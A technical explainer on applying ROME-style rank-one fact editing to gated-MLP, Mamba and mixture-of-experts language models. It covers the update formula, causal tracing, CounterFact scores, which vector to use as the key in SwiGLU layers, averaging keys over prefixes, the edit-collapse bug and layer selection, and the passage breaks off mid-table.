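# Applying ROME-style rank-one fact edits to Llama, Mamba and mixture-of-experts models

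## What ROME does and what it assumes about a model

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. For example, if a model continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", ROME computes a small correction to one of the model's weight matrices so that the model answers "Paris" instead, and ideally does so for any other wording of the question. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study where language models store facts, and tested it mostly on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They did not intend it as a practical tool for large-scale updates, though later methods for that purpose build on it.

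Many open models now have a different architecture from the GPT-style models used to develop ROME. Llama and Qwen have a gate inside each MLP, Mamba has no MLP, and mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS divide the MLP into many small ones. ROME's formula doesn't depend on these differences, but its inputs (which matrix, which vector, which layer) do. Meng and colleagues chose those inputs through experiments on GPT-style models.

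### The layer and its last matrix

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer adds two things to that vector. Attention adds information gathered from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each token by itself and adds its own output. For token $i$ at layer $l$ of GPT-2:

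$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output; $\gamma$ is a normalization step and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix $W_{fc}$ expands the vector from 1,600 numbers to 6,400, and the down-projection $W_{proj}$ reduces it back to 1,600. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel rather than in sequence, but its MLP has the same two matrices and no gate.

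ROME changes only the down-projection, from here on simply $W$. The vector that enters it is the key $k$, the vector it returns is the value $v$, and so $Wk = v$. (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own, which are unrelated.)

The idea that an MLP stores keys and values predates ROME. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) took 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model and collected the text passages that activated each one most strongly. Human annotators found at least one recognizable pattern for every neuron, such as passages that end in a time range. On that account, each neuron is a separate memory whose weights in the first matrix detect a pattern and whose weights in the second contribute something to the prediction. ROME instead treats the MLP's whole hidden vector, all 6,400 numbers, as one key. This makes the method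 easier to port to other models, because the algebra needs no assumption about single neurons or about how the earlier part of the MLP produced the key.

Any matrix can work as a memory in this sense. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which used the idea to edit image generators, begins with the easy case in which all keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Then $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ returns every stored value exactly, because the terms for all the other keys vanish. However, the number of perpendicular keys can't exceed the number of dimensions in a key, and real keys overlap. The classical solution, from Teuvo Kohonen's work in the 1970s, is to choose the matrix with the smallest total squared error over all pairs. An edit then has to add one pair to a matrix that already stores many, and disturb the rest as little as possible.

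### The update

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, write the problem in its plainest form:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K_0 - W K_0\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

$\hat W$ is the edited matrix. The columns of $K_0$ are keys from ordinary text, whose outputs should stay as they were. $k_*$ is the key of the subject (the Space Needle) and $v_*$ the value that makes the model give the new answer. The norm is a sum of squares over all entries. So the new matrix must return $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly, and among all the matrices that do, ROME picks the one that changes the other outputs least. The solution is $\hat W = W + \Delta$ with

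$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

where $C = K_0K_0^\top$ is the key covariance (strictly an uncentered second-moment matrix, since nobody subtracts the mean). The first factor, $v_* - Wk_*$, is the difference between the output the edit needs and the output $W$ gives now. The second is a row vector, and the denominator is a single number. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, hence the name. In GPT-2 XL the edit touches all ten million or so entries of $W$, but 1,600 plus 6,400 numbers describe it completely.

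It helps to ask what the edit does to some other key $k$. Multiplying out, its output moves by the same vector $v_* - Wk_*$, scaled by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for $k_*$ itself. It should be close to 1 for the Space Needle in a differently worded sentence, or the new fact will not carry over, and close to 0 for the Eiffel Tower or a comma. Much of this separation comes from $C^{-1}$, which discounts the directions that keys in ordinary text share, so two keys that are similar only in those directions hardly interact. The new answer enters the update only through $v_*$, because the row vector depends only on the key and $C$, as Bau and colleagues point out.

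To estimate $C$, Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys from all tokens, not just names. The same matrix works for every edit at that layer. It is invertible if the sample contains enough linearly independent keys, at least 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, as Gupta and colleagues note. Summing or averaging over the sample gives the same $\Delta$, because the scale of $C$ cancels.

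To compute the key $k_*$, ROME runs the subject through the model after each of a set of short random prefixes (50 in the paper's main text, 20 in its appendix) and averages the inputs to $W$ at the subject's last token. To find the value $v_*$, it uses gradient descent to search for an MLP output at that token that makes the new object likely, with a penalty for changing the model's continuations of "[subject] is a". The weights stay fixed during this search and change only when ROME applies $\Delta$.

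### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used an experiment they call causal tracing to choose which layer to edit and to settle on the last token of the subject, because the algebra doesn't determine either. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt that it completes correctly.

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenter saves every internal state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. This obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". The third run repeats the corruption but restores one saved state, at one token and one layer, before the rest of the computation proceeds. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information that mattered for the prediction. The state's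 indirect effect is the gain in that probability over the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted one. Restoring a single residual-stream state, at layer 15 of the last subject token, brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss. This early site was the new finding. States just before the prediction also had strong effects, but those were expected because the model computes its answer from them.

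Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately to see which were responsible. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs and only 1.6 for attention outputs. In a further test, they restored hidden states while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring early layers no longer helped, but most of the effect remained for higher layers, which suggests that the MLPs in between turn the subject's name into knowledge about the subject. The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

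They placed the GPT-2 XL edit at layer 18, near the center of the MLP effect. But a window of ten layers out of 48 can only identify a region, and they conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold a given fact equally well. To check their choice, they tried edits at many combinations of layer and token. Edits at the last subject token worked best, with generalization and specificity both peaking in the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues, who take their choices from the same work, list the layers as 17 for GPT-2 XL and 5 for GPT-J. The difference of one for GPT-2 XL seems to come from counting layers from zero, and overlooking it could lead to editing the wrong layer.

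### CounterFact and the 2022 scores

A useful edit should hold when the statement is reworded and leave other facts unchanged. An older test, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), uses a set of question-answering records to check both. It measures whether the new answer is the model's top prediction for the edited statement and for a paraphrase, and whether the model still answers an unrelated question as before. On 10,000 records with GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 99.8% on the statement and 88.1% on the paraphrase. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 24.2%, the same as without any edit. Meng and colleagues put little weight on that last result because zsRE picks its unrelated questions at random, while an edit is most likely to damage facts close to the edited one.

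They therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record asks for a false fact that the model considers unlikely beforehand, and comes with two paraphrases and ten "neighborhood" prompts. The neighbors are other subjects that share the original answer: for an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, they might include the Louvre. The main metrics are:

- **Efficacy:** the share of edited prompts on which the new object is more probable than the true one.
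- **Generalization:** the same share on the paraphrases.
- **Specificity:** the share of neighborhood prompts on which the true object is still more probable than the new one.
- **Score (S):** the harmonic mean of these three, which one bad value pulls down sharply.

Two further measures apply to longer generated text. Fluency drops when the text becomes repetitive, and consistency measures how similar the text is to reference articles about things that really have the new property.

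The original results, from 2022, cover 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J:

| Model | Score | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, after ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, after ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The unedited rows give the baseline for specificity, which is below 100 because the models get some neighboring facts wrong before any edit. ROME lowered specificity by 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% efficacy on both models, but specificity fell to 40.4 on GPT-2 XL and 10.3 on GPT-J. Fine-tuning with a cap on the weight changes mostly preserved neighboring facts but failed on paraphrases, with generalization below 50 on both models.

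These measures are fairly lenient. Efficacy compares only two words, so an edit counts as a success if "Paris" is more probable than "Seattle", even if some third word is more probable than both. The average margins are a little more informative. On GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and by 62.7 on paraphrases. The metrics also miss some kinds of damage. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Office. An edit also works in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris needs a separate edit before it will name the Space Needle when asked about landmarks there.

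He, Chen and colleagues (2026) recently reran ROME on GPT-J and got similar results. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, they edited layer 5 on 100 CounterFact cases and measured an efficacy of 100, a generalization of 99.5 and a specificity of 76.3. Their overall score of 90.9 is not comparable with the table because it is a plain average that includes fluency and consistency.

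### MEMIT: many facts at once

ROME handles one fact per update, and repeated updates to the same matrix soon interfere with one another. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, which does not require $\hat W k_*$ to equal $v_*$ exactly. It collects the keys of all new facts in a matrix $K_1$ and their values in $V_1$, and minimizes the squared error on new and old pairs together, which gives $\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)K_1^\top(\lambda C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$. $C$ is an average over sampled keys, and the weight $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how much the old associations count. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, working upward and recomputing the keys after each layer. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8, against 50.3 for ROME applied 10,000 times in a row. ROME did well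 up to ten edits but was already declining at 32. Relaxing the constraint was not the important change. Gupta and colleagues compared MEMIT with a stabilized version of ROME on single edits to a single layer of GPT-J, and both scored 92.34. They also derived a batched update that keeps the exact constraint, and it performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000.

### What a port has to check

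The update is linear algebra and holds for any matrix with an invertible $C$. Whether it changes a fact, and only that fact, depends on five assumptions about the model.

1. **There is a linear map whose output reaches the residual stream.** ROME needs a matrix with an input it can record and an output it can set. In GPT-2 and GPT-J the down-projection fits, and its output goes straight into the stream. The image generators that Bau and colleagues edited have nonlinear steps after the matrix, so there the update required a numerical search instead of a closed formula. A gated MLP forms its key differently but still ends in a down-projection.

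2. **One vector at the last subject token identifies the subject.** This holds on average and fails in particular cases. When Meng and colleagues traced single prompts, the decisive token in "Mitsubishi Electric" was in "Mitsubishi", and in "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows". The vector also has to stay similar when the sentence changes. He and colleagues found that generalization in GPT-J fell from 99.5 at layer 5 to 73.0 at layer 20, and they suspect that keys in later layers depend more on the wording.

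3. **The model recalls facts in early or middle MLPs.** The evidence from newer models is mixed. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports the GPT-2 pattern in Llama models but stronger effects in early attention layers for models based on Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds an early MLP site in all four models it traces, Qwen included, with early attention as a secondary contributor there.

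4. **Tracing shows where to edit.** Meng and colleagues chose their layers this way, although Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing results explain almost none of the variation in edit success on GPT-J.

5. **One matrix handles every token, so one covariance describes its keys.** ROME estimates $C$ from all the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia, which makes sense if all of them pass through $W$. In a mixture-of-experts layer each expert's matrix receives only the tokens that the router sends to it, and a rarely used expert may see few of them.

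## Choosing the weight matrix and the key in a gated MLP

Each MLP in a Llama or Qwen model has three weight matrices, one more than in GPT-2. The additional matrix produces a gate, a vector that multiplies the up-projection's output coordinate by coordinate. ROME can still edit the down-projection with the same formula, but the key is now the product of these two vectors. An edit that uses either vector alone as the key misses its target.

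### The SwiGLU formula

For an input $x$, which is the residual stream after normalization, the gated MLP computes

$$m = W_{down}\big[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x)\odot (W_{up}\,x)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ applies to each coordinate separately. SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. $W_{down}$ is the matrix $W$ in the ROME update.

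Shazeer (2020) introduced this layer in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* and named it SwiGLU. It replaces the sigmoid in the gated linear unit, which Yann Dauphin and colleagues proposed in 2016, with SiLU. Shazeer compared eight versions of the MLP in an encoder-decoder model. The gated versions have a third matrix, so he cut their hidden size from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. After full training, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A version that multiplies the two branches without any nonlinear function reached 1.648, so most of the gain came with the multiplication. Shazeer did not explain the gain.

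PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Mistral uses it too. Gemma-2 uses GeGLU, which has GELU in the gate instead of SiLU. The choice of key is the same for both.

### Which of three vectors is the key

*Prox* (2026), a method for skipping unneeded hidden coordinates, gives each of the three vectors inside the MLP its own name. In simpler terms, they are:

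- the **up branch**, $u = W_{up}\,x$
- the **gate**, $g = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x)$
- the **product**, $k = g \odot u$

The gate $g$, the up branch $u$ and their product all have the same length, so the update formula runs without an error on any of them. However, ROME guarantees that $\hat W k_* = v_*$, which is only useful if $k_*$ is the vector that the model multiplies by $\hat W$. In a gated MLP, that vector is the product, the only one of the three that a fixed matrix maps to the output. The output can also be written as $W_{down}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,u$, but then the matrix in front of $u$ contains the gate and changes with every token. The same applies to the gate, with the roles reversed.

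Treating an MLP as many single-neuron memories gives the same key vector. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) writes the MLP output as a sum over the columns of $W_{down}$, weighting each column by the product of its gate and up values.

A small example shows what the other two vectors do to an edit. Suppose the hidden vector has only two coordinates and $C$ is the identity matrix. At the last token of the subject, the up branch is $(2, 1)$ and the gate is $(0.5, -0.2)$, so the true key is

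$$k_* = (2 \times 0.5,\ 1 \times (-0.2)) = (1.0,\ -0.2)$$

Let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the intended change in the output. If someone builds the update on some other vector $q$, the update is $\Delta = r\,q^\top/(q^\top q)$. The model still multiplies it by the true key, so the output changes by

$$\Delta k_* = r\,\frac{q^\top k_*}{q^\top q}$$

The fraction is the share of the intended change that the edit writes.

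| Vector used as key | $q^\top k_*$ | $q^\top q$ | Share written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up branch $(2, 1)$ | $2 \times 1.0 + 1 \times (-0.2) = 1.8$ | $4 + 1 = 5$ | 36% |
| Gate $(0.5, -0.2)$ | $0.5 \times 1.0 + (-0.2)\times(-0.2) = 0.54$ | $0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$ | 186% |
| Product $(1.0, -0.2)$ | $1.0 + 0.04 = 1.04$ | $1.0 + 0.04 = 1.04$ | 100% |

With $C = I$, the share of the change written by an edit built on the up branch is an average of the gate values, weighted by the squares of the up values: $(4 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-0.2))/5 = 0.36$. The edit is therefore too weak whenever the gate values are mostly small. If the gate were $(-0.2, 0.1)$, the true key would be $(-0.4, 0.1)$ and the edit would write −14% of the change, moving the output away from the target. An edit built on the gate writes a share equal to a weighted average of the up values, which can be any size.

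This mistake is easy to miss in the usual scores. Efficacy only measures whether the new object is more probable than the old one, so an edit that writes 36% of the intended change may still pass. An edit that overshoots to 186% would probably pass too. A more direct test is to run the edited model on the subject and compare the output of the down-projection with $v_*$.

The example also assumes that $r$ is correct, which is true if the code reads the current output from the model. If the code instead computes that output by multiplying $W$ by the wrong vector, both the direction and the size of the change are wrong.

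A symmetry of the SwiGLU layer gives another reason to use the product, and to use $C$ with it. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a coordinate of the up branch by any positive number $c$ and dividing the matching column of $W_{down}$ by $c$ leaves the MLP's function unchanged. The scale of each key coordinate is therefore partly arbitrary, and the quality of an edit should not depend on it.

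If the key is the product and $C$ is estimated from the same model, multiplying an up coordinate by $c$ and compensating in the down projection doesn't change the edit's effect on the edited subject or any other token. The key coordinate grows by $c$, $C^{-1}$ shrinks to match, and the factors cancel. They don't cancel if the gate is used as the key. In the example, doubling the first up coordinate changes the true key to $(2, -0.2)$ and $C$ to $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. An edit built on the gate then writes $0.29/0.1025$, or 283% of the intended change, up from 186%, even though the model behaves the same. An edit built on the up branch still writes 36%, which is unaffected by the rescaling but wrong. Leaving out $C$, which some implementations allow, loses the invariance even for the correct key, because the edit's effect on other tokens then depends on the arbitrary scales.

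### What papers and code call the key

Both of the wrong vectors match phrases in the editing literature. Meng and colleagues described the key as the vector "after the non-linearity" inside the MLP. This was accurate for GPT-2, where the output of the nonlinearity goes straight into the down-projection, but in a Llama MLP the vector right after the nonlinearity is the gate. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) call the key the MLP's "up-projection activation" in *SUIT*, a method that restricts edits to selected subspaces, and their experiments include LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. That phrase literally describes the up branch, but it is probably shorthand for the product of the gate and the up branch, because they also write that the down-projection maps the key to the value, which is true only of the product.

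Two other papers keep the old ungated formula for ordinary models. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the key as $\sigma(W_{in}\,\gamma(\cdot))$, with a single input matrix and no gate, and tests on LLaMA3 as well as GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Its verbal description of the key, "the entire intermediate FFN activation", fits both designs. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also gives the ungated formula for ordinary models, but uses the gated one for mixture-of-experts layers, where every expert has its own key. Its term "post-gate feature" is a good name for the product. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) gives the gated key for ordinary models too, as $k = \sigma(W_{gate}\,u)\odot(W_{up}\,u)$, where $u$ is the MLP's input rather than the up branch.

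The safest definition of the key is the input to the edited matrix, with no reference to the nonlinearity. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines keys as the representations before the down-projection, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) likewise treats the input to $W_{down}$ as ROME's key. This definition works for any architecture with a suitable linear map, including Mamba, whose gate is in a different kind of block.

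Typical ROME code attaches a hook to a module that the user names in a configuration file, and records the module's input as the key instead of computing the key from a formula. In common Llama implementations, the three matrices are named `gate_proj`, `up_proj` and `down_proj`. If the configuration names `down_proj`, the hook records the product of the gate and up branches, whatever it is called in the accompanying paper. The risk of using the wrong key is greater for someone who writes the key computation from scratch, or who already stores the outputs of `gate_proj` and `up_proj` and wants to reuse them.

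### Averaging over prefixes

When ROME averages the key over random prefixes in a gated MLP, the code has to multiply the gate and up values for each prefix before averaging. For example, if one coordinate has a gate of 1 and an up value of 2 after the first prefix, and both are 0 after the second, the products are 2 and 0, so the mean key is 1. Averaging first gives a mean gate of 0.5 and a mean up value of 1, whose product is 0.5.

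The difference between the two results is the covariance of the gate and the up value across prefixes. It is zero only if the gate and the up value are uncorrelated, which the layer does not ensure, since both depend on the same input. A simpler version of the same rule applies to GPT-2, where the average comes after the GELU function.

In this example, the wrong order doubles the edit. With the correct mean of 1 as the key, the edit writes 200% of the intended change after the first prefix and nothing after the second, an average of 100%. With 0.5 as the key, it writes 400% and nothing, an average of 200%. The correct mean always gives an average of 100% over the prefixes used to compute it, for any number of prefixes and coordinates, because the share written is linear in each prefix's key.

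A correctly averaged key can still cause trouble if the code uses it in only part of the formula. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that the official ROME code used the averaged key in the row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ but used a key computed without any prefix in one place in the denominator. Usually the two keys are similar and mixing them does little harm. For some subjects they are very different, the denominator is almost zero, and the update becomes enormous.

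Yang and colleagues compared facts whose edits were known to ruin a model with 1,000 ordinary ones. In Llama2-7b, the average size of the denominator was 0.01 for the first group and 2.63 for the second. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity on a sample of ordinary text from 33 to more than 10,000. When they used the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity after an edit was 33.2.

Using consistent keys stopped the collapse but did not make the edits work. Efficacy on Llama2-7b's collapse cases was only 18.65%, because the test prompts had no prefix and their keys were still far from the averaged key. Adding a random prefix to the test prompts raised efficacy to 91.27%. That helps explain the failure, but users can't be expected to add random text before their questions. The problem is rare for Llama2-7b, with only 21 such cases in CounterFact, each with a subject that ends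 in a period.

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently traced the collapse of GPT-J to the same inconsistency. It tested two repairs, using either averaged keys throughout or unprefixed keys throughout, and both preserved edit performance better than the original code. Either kind of key can therefore work, as long as the code uses the same one everywhere. More recent implementations of ROME for Llama are often adapted from the original code, so any port is worth checking for this inconsistency.

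### Editing the gate or up matrix instead

A GitHub user, Wenyue, asked why a Llama implementation of editing changes `down_proj` and not `gate_proj` or `up_proj`. All three are linear maps, so ROME's algebra would work for each. For the gate and up matrices, the key would be $x$, the normalized residual stream. This vector is shorter than the hidden vector, so its covariance matrix is smaller and takes less computation to estimate and invert.

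The difficulty is in the value. ROME finds $v_*$ as an output of the whole MLP. If the edit is in the down-projection, $v_*$ is directly the output that the edited matrix has to return. If the edit is in $W_{up}$, the new up branch must first pass through the multiplication by the gate and then through $W_{down}$ before it becomes an MLP output. So a change $d$ in the up branch has to satisfy

$$W_{down}(g \odot d) = r$$

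When a coordinate's gate value is close to zero, changing the up branch has almost no effect on that coordinate of the key. In the worked example the second gate value is −0.2, so raising the second key coordinate by 1 takes a change of −5 in the up branch. With a gate value of 0.001 it would take a change of 1,000, and with a gate value of exactly 0 no change in the up branch could raise it.

Other coordinates can often make up for this, because the hidden vector is longer than the output and the equation usually has many solutions. One can choose the smallest solution $d$ and write it into $W_{up}$ with a rank-one update, but the edit is exact for only one gate vector. A different prefix changes the gate, so the same $d$ changes the output differently.

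The side effects are harder to control for the same reason. An edit to the down-projection moves every token's output along the same vector $r$, but an edit to $W_{up}$ moves it along $W_{down}(g' \odot d)$, where $g'$ is that token's gate, so the direction varies from token to token. Using the covariance of $x$ would keep the outputs of $W_{up}$ nearly unchanged on ordinary text, but not necessarily the outputs of the MLP. The gate might sometimes block the edit for unrelated tokens, but the update formula does nothing to make this happen.

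Editing $W_{gate}$ has the same problems, plus those caused by the nonlinear function. As before, a coordinate whose up value is near zero can't move. SiLU also never returns a value below about −0.28, so some targets can't be reached. In the worked example, the second up value is 1, so no change to $W_{gate}$ can bring the second key coordinate down to −0.5. For SiLU outputs between −0.28 and 0, two different inputs give the same result, and the editor has to pick one.

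These are arguments against a closed formula for the gate and up matrices, and they don't show that the matrices are unable to take in new facts. Gradient descent does not have to invert anything. For a single token, the gradient with respect to $W_{up}$ is

$$\big(g \odot W_{down}^\top \delta\big)\,x^\top$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output. It is close to zero in the coordinates where the gate is closed, so training leaves those alone and uses the others.

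Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, tested this on LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all of which have gated MLPs. In every layer, they separately fine-tuned five parts on 1,000 zsRE facts: the whole layer, the attention block, the whole MLP, the up matrix and the down matrix. Almost every choice, including the up matrix, led to near-perfect success on the edited facts. The down matrix was the most stable across layers. Fine-tuning larger parts generalized better to paraphrases, while fine-tuning only the up or down matrix did less damage to the model's general abilities, measured on mathematics, general knowledge and translation. They ultimately chose a down matrix for LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 and a whole layer for Mistral.

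The experiment didn't test the gate matrix on its own, so it provides little evidence about it. It suggests that the up matrix can store an edited fact about as well as the down matrix. The down matrix's advantage for ROME is mainly that $v_*$ is its output, so one linear equation is enough.

Gradient methods are also sensitive to arbitrary scales. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that rescaling an up coordinate and its column in $W_{down}$ can change the size of their gradients while leaving the MLP's function unchanged. The same fine-tuning edit could therefore affect two identically behaving models differently, whereas ROME with a proper $C$ would have the same effect on both.

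### How gated keys differ from GELU keys

In GPT-2 and GPT-J, each key coordinate is the output of a GELU function, which can be arbitrarily large but never falls below about −0.17. A gated key coordinate has no lower bound, because the gate value is multiplied by an up value that can have either sign and any size. The gate value stays above −0.28, but when it is large and the up value is negative, the coordinate can be large and negative.

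Keys can also grow faster with their inputs in a gated MLP than in an ungated one. GELU is nearly linear for large positive inputs, so in an ungated MLP, doubling its input roughly doubles the key coordinate. A gated MLP multiplies the gate by the up branch, so when the gate is open, doubling the inputs to both makes the coordinate about four times as large. Normalization before the MLP limits the overall size of $x$, but both branches can still be large in the same coordinate.

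Several consequences for editing seem likely from the formulas alone, though they are inferences and not measurements:

- **Estimating $C$ may take more text.** The entries on the diagonal of $C$ are sums of squared key coordinates. A token at which both branches are ten times their typical size has a key coordinate 100 times the typical one, and its square is 10,000 times as large. In a sample of 100,000 keys, that single token would count for a tenth as much as all the others together. With a GELU key ten times the typical size, it would count for a thousandth.
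- **Keys may vary more with the wording.** If a new context raises both branches by 10%, the product rises by 21%. If the two move in opposite directions, on the other hand, the changes partly cancel.
- **Unrelated keys may overlap less before whitening.** GELU keys have few large negative coordinates, so products of two keys tend to add up. Gated keys have both signs, and more of the terms can cancel. $C^{-1}$ already removes much of the shared component in GPT-2, so the practical difference could be small.

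Existing measurements on gated models don't isolate the effect of the gate. In their study of collapse, Yang and colleagues found that the representations of the first token in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J quickly become much more concentrated through the layers than those of later tokens. They did not see this in Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b or Llama3-8b. The gated MLP is not the only possible explanation, because these three models also have tokenizers that put a special token at the start of every text, so the subject is never first. When the researchers removed that token, the Llama and Mistral models collapsed too.

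The best direct evidence on how stable gated keys are comes from Yan and colleagues. On 100 CounterFact samples, they measured how similar a subject's key in LLaMA-2 stays when the text changes, using the same $C^{-1}$-weighted product that determines how far an edit carries over (1 for an unchanged key). When they added 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt, the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. For rephrased subjects, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", it generally fell below 0.4, in some cases to the level of a random key. A rephrased subject would receive roughly 40% of the intended change or less, about as little as the up-branch edit wrote in the worked example, even though the edit uses the correct key. The keys for some unrelated subjects also overlapped, such as those for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant.

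It's not clear how much of this is due to the gate. Yan and colleagues did not run the same measurement on GPT-2 or GPT-J, and He and colleagues' results on GPT-J suggest that keys in an MLP without a gate also depend on the wording, at least in later layers. To address the problem, Yan and colleagues leave the MLP unchanged and train a small adapter that brings the keys for different wordings of a subject closer together. Across LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen-2, the adapter raised success on their robustness tests by up to 66.4 percentage points.

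## Choosing the layer to edit

Every layer of a Llama or Qwen model has a down-projection, so an editor who has settled on the matrix and the key still has to choose among 32 layers in Llama-3-8B or 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The editor can use causal tracing to look for the layers where the model recalls facts, or run a direct sweep, which means editing each layer in turn with the same facts and comparing the scores. When the results differ, the sweep is the better guide because it measures edit quality directly.

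### What each method costs

Tracing needs only forward passes. For each fact, the code runs the clean and the corrupted prompt once, then runs the corrupted prompt again for every state it restores. In a 32-layer model, separately restoring the full state, the MLP output and the attention output at each layer for the last subject token takes 96 restoration runs per fact, or 9,600 for 100 facts. Mapping every token of a ten-token prompt takes ten times as many.

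A sweep takes more compute and memory. Each edit needs its own gradient search for $v_*$ and 13 test prompts. With 1,000 CounterFact facts and 32 layers, that makes 32,000 edits and 416,000 test prompts, and the code has to restore the original weights after every edit. Each layer also needs its own key covariance $C$. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 coordinates, so one $C$ takes about 0.8 GB in 32-bit numbers and all 32 take about 26 GB. However, a single pass over the Wikipedia sample can collect the keys for every layer.

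In practice the gap can be smaller. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, timed both methods on GPT-2 XL and found that tracing sometimes took as long as the sweep, particularly on a dataset with long prompts. They also proposed a faster method based on gradients. For each layer $L$ it computes

$$\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old answer}_i)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new answer}_i)$$

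where $\theta_L$ are the layer's MLP weights, $\ell$ is the model's loss and $i$ runs over a set of trial facts. The layer with the largest sum wins, after the removal of outliers. This ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than the sweep.

### Tracing 17 models

The GPT-2 results put recall in the middle MLPs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe and colleagues checked whether this holds elsewhere by tracing recall in 17 models: five from the GPT family, three LLaMA, five Qwen2.5 and four distilled DeepSeek. For each model, they sampled 100 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly, then ran three tests, looking mainly at the last subject token.

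The restoration test is ordinary causal tracing, run separately on the attention and MLP outputs. The largest effects came from the early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models and from early attention in the Qwen-based models.

The severing test, which Meng and colleagues also ran on GPT-2 XL, starts from a run with a restored state and holds one module's output at its corrupted value. If the restored state needs that module to produce the answer, the recovery shrinks. Choe and colleagues applied this to the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated, which for attention in the Qwen-based models was around the fourth layer. They reported how much of the recovery disappeared:

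| Model | Severing the MLP | Severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
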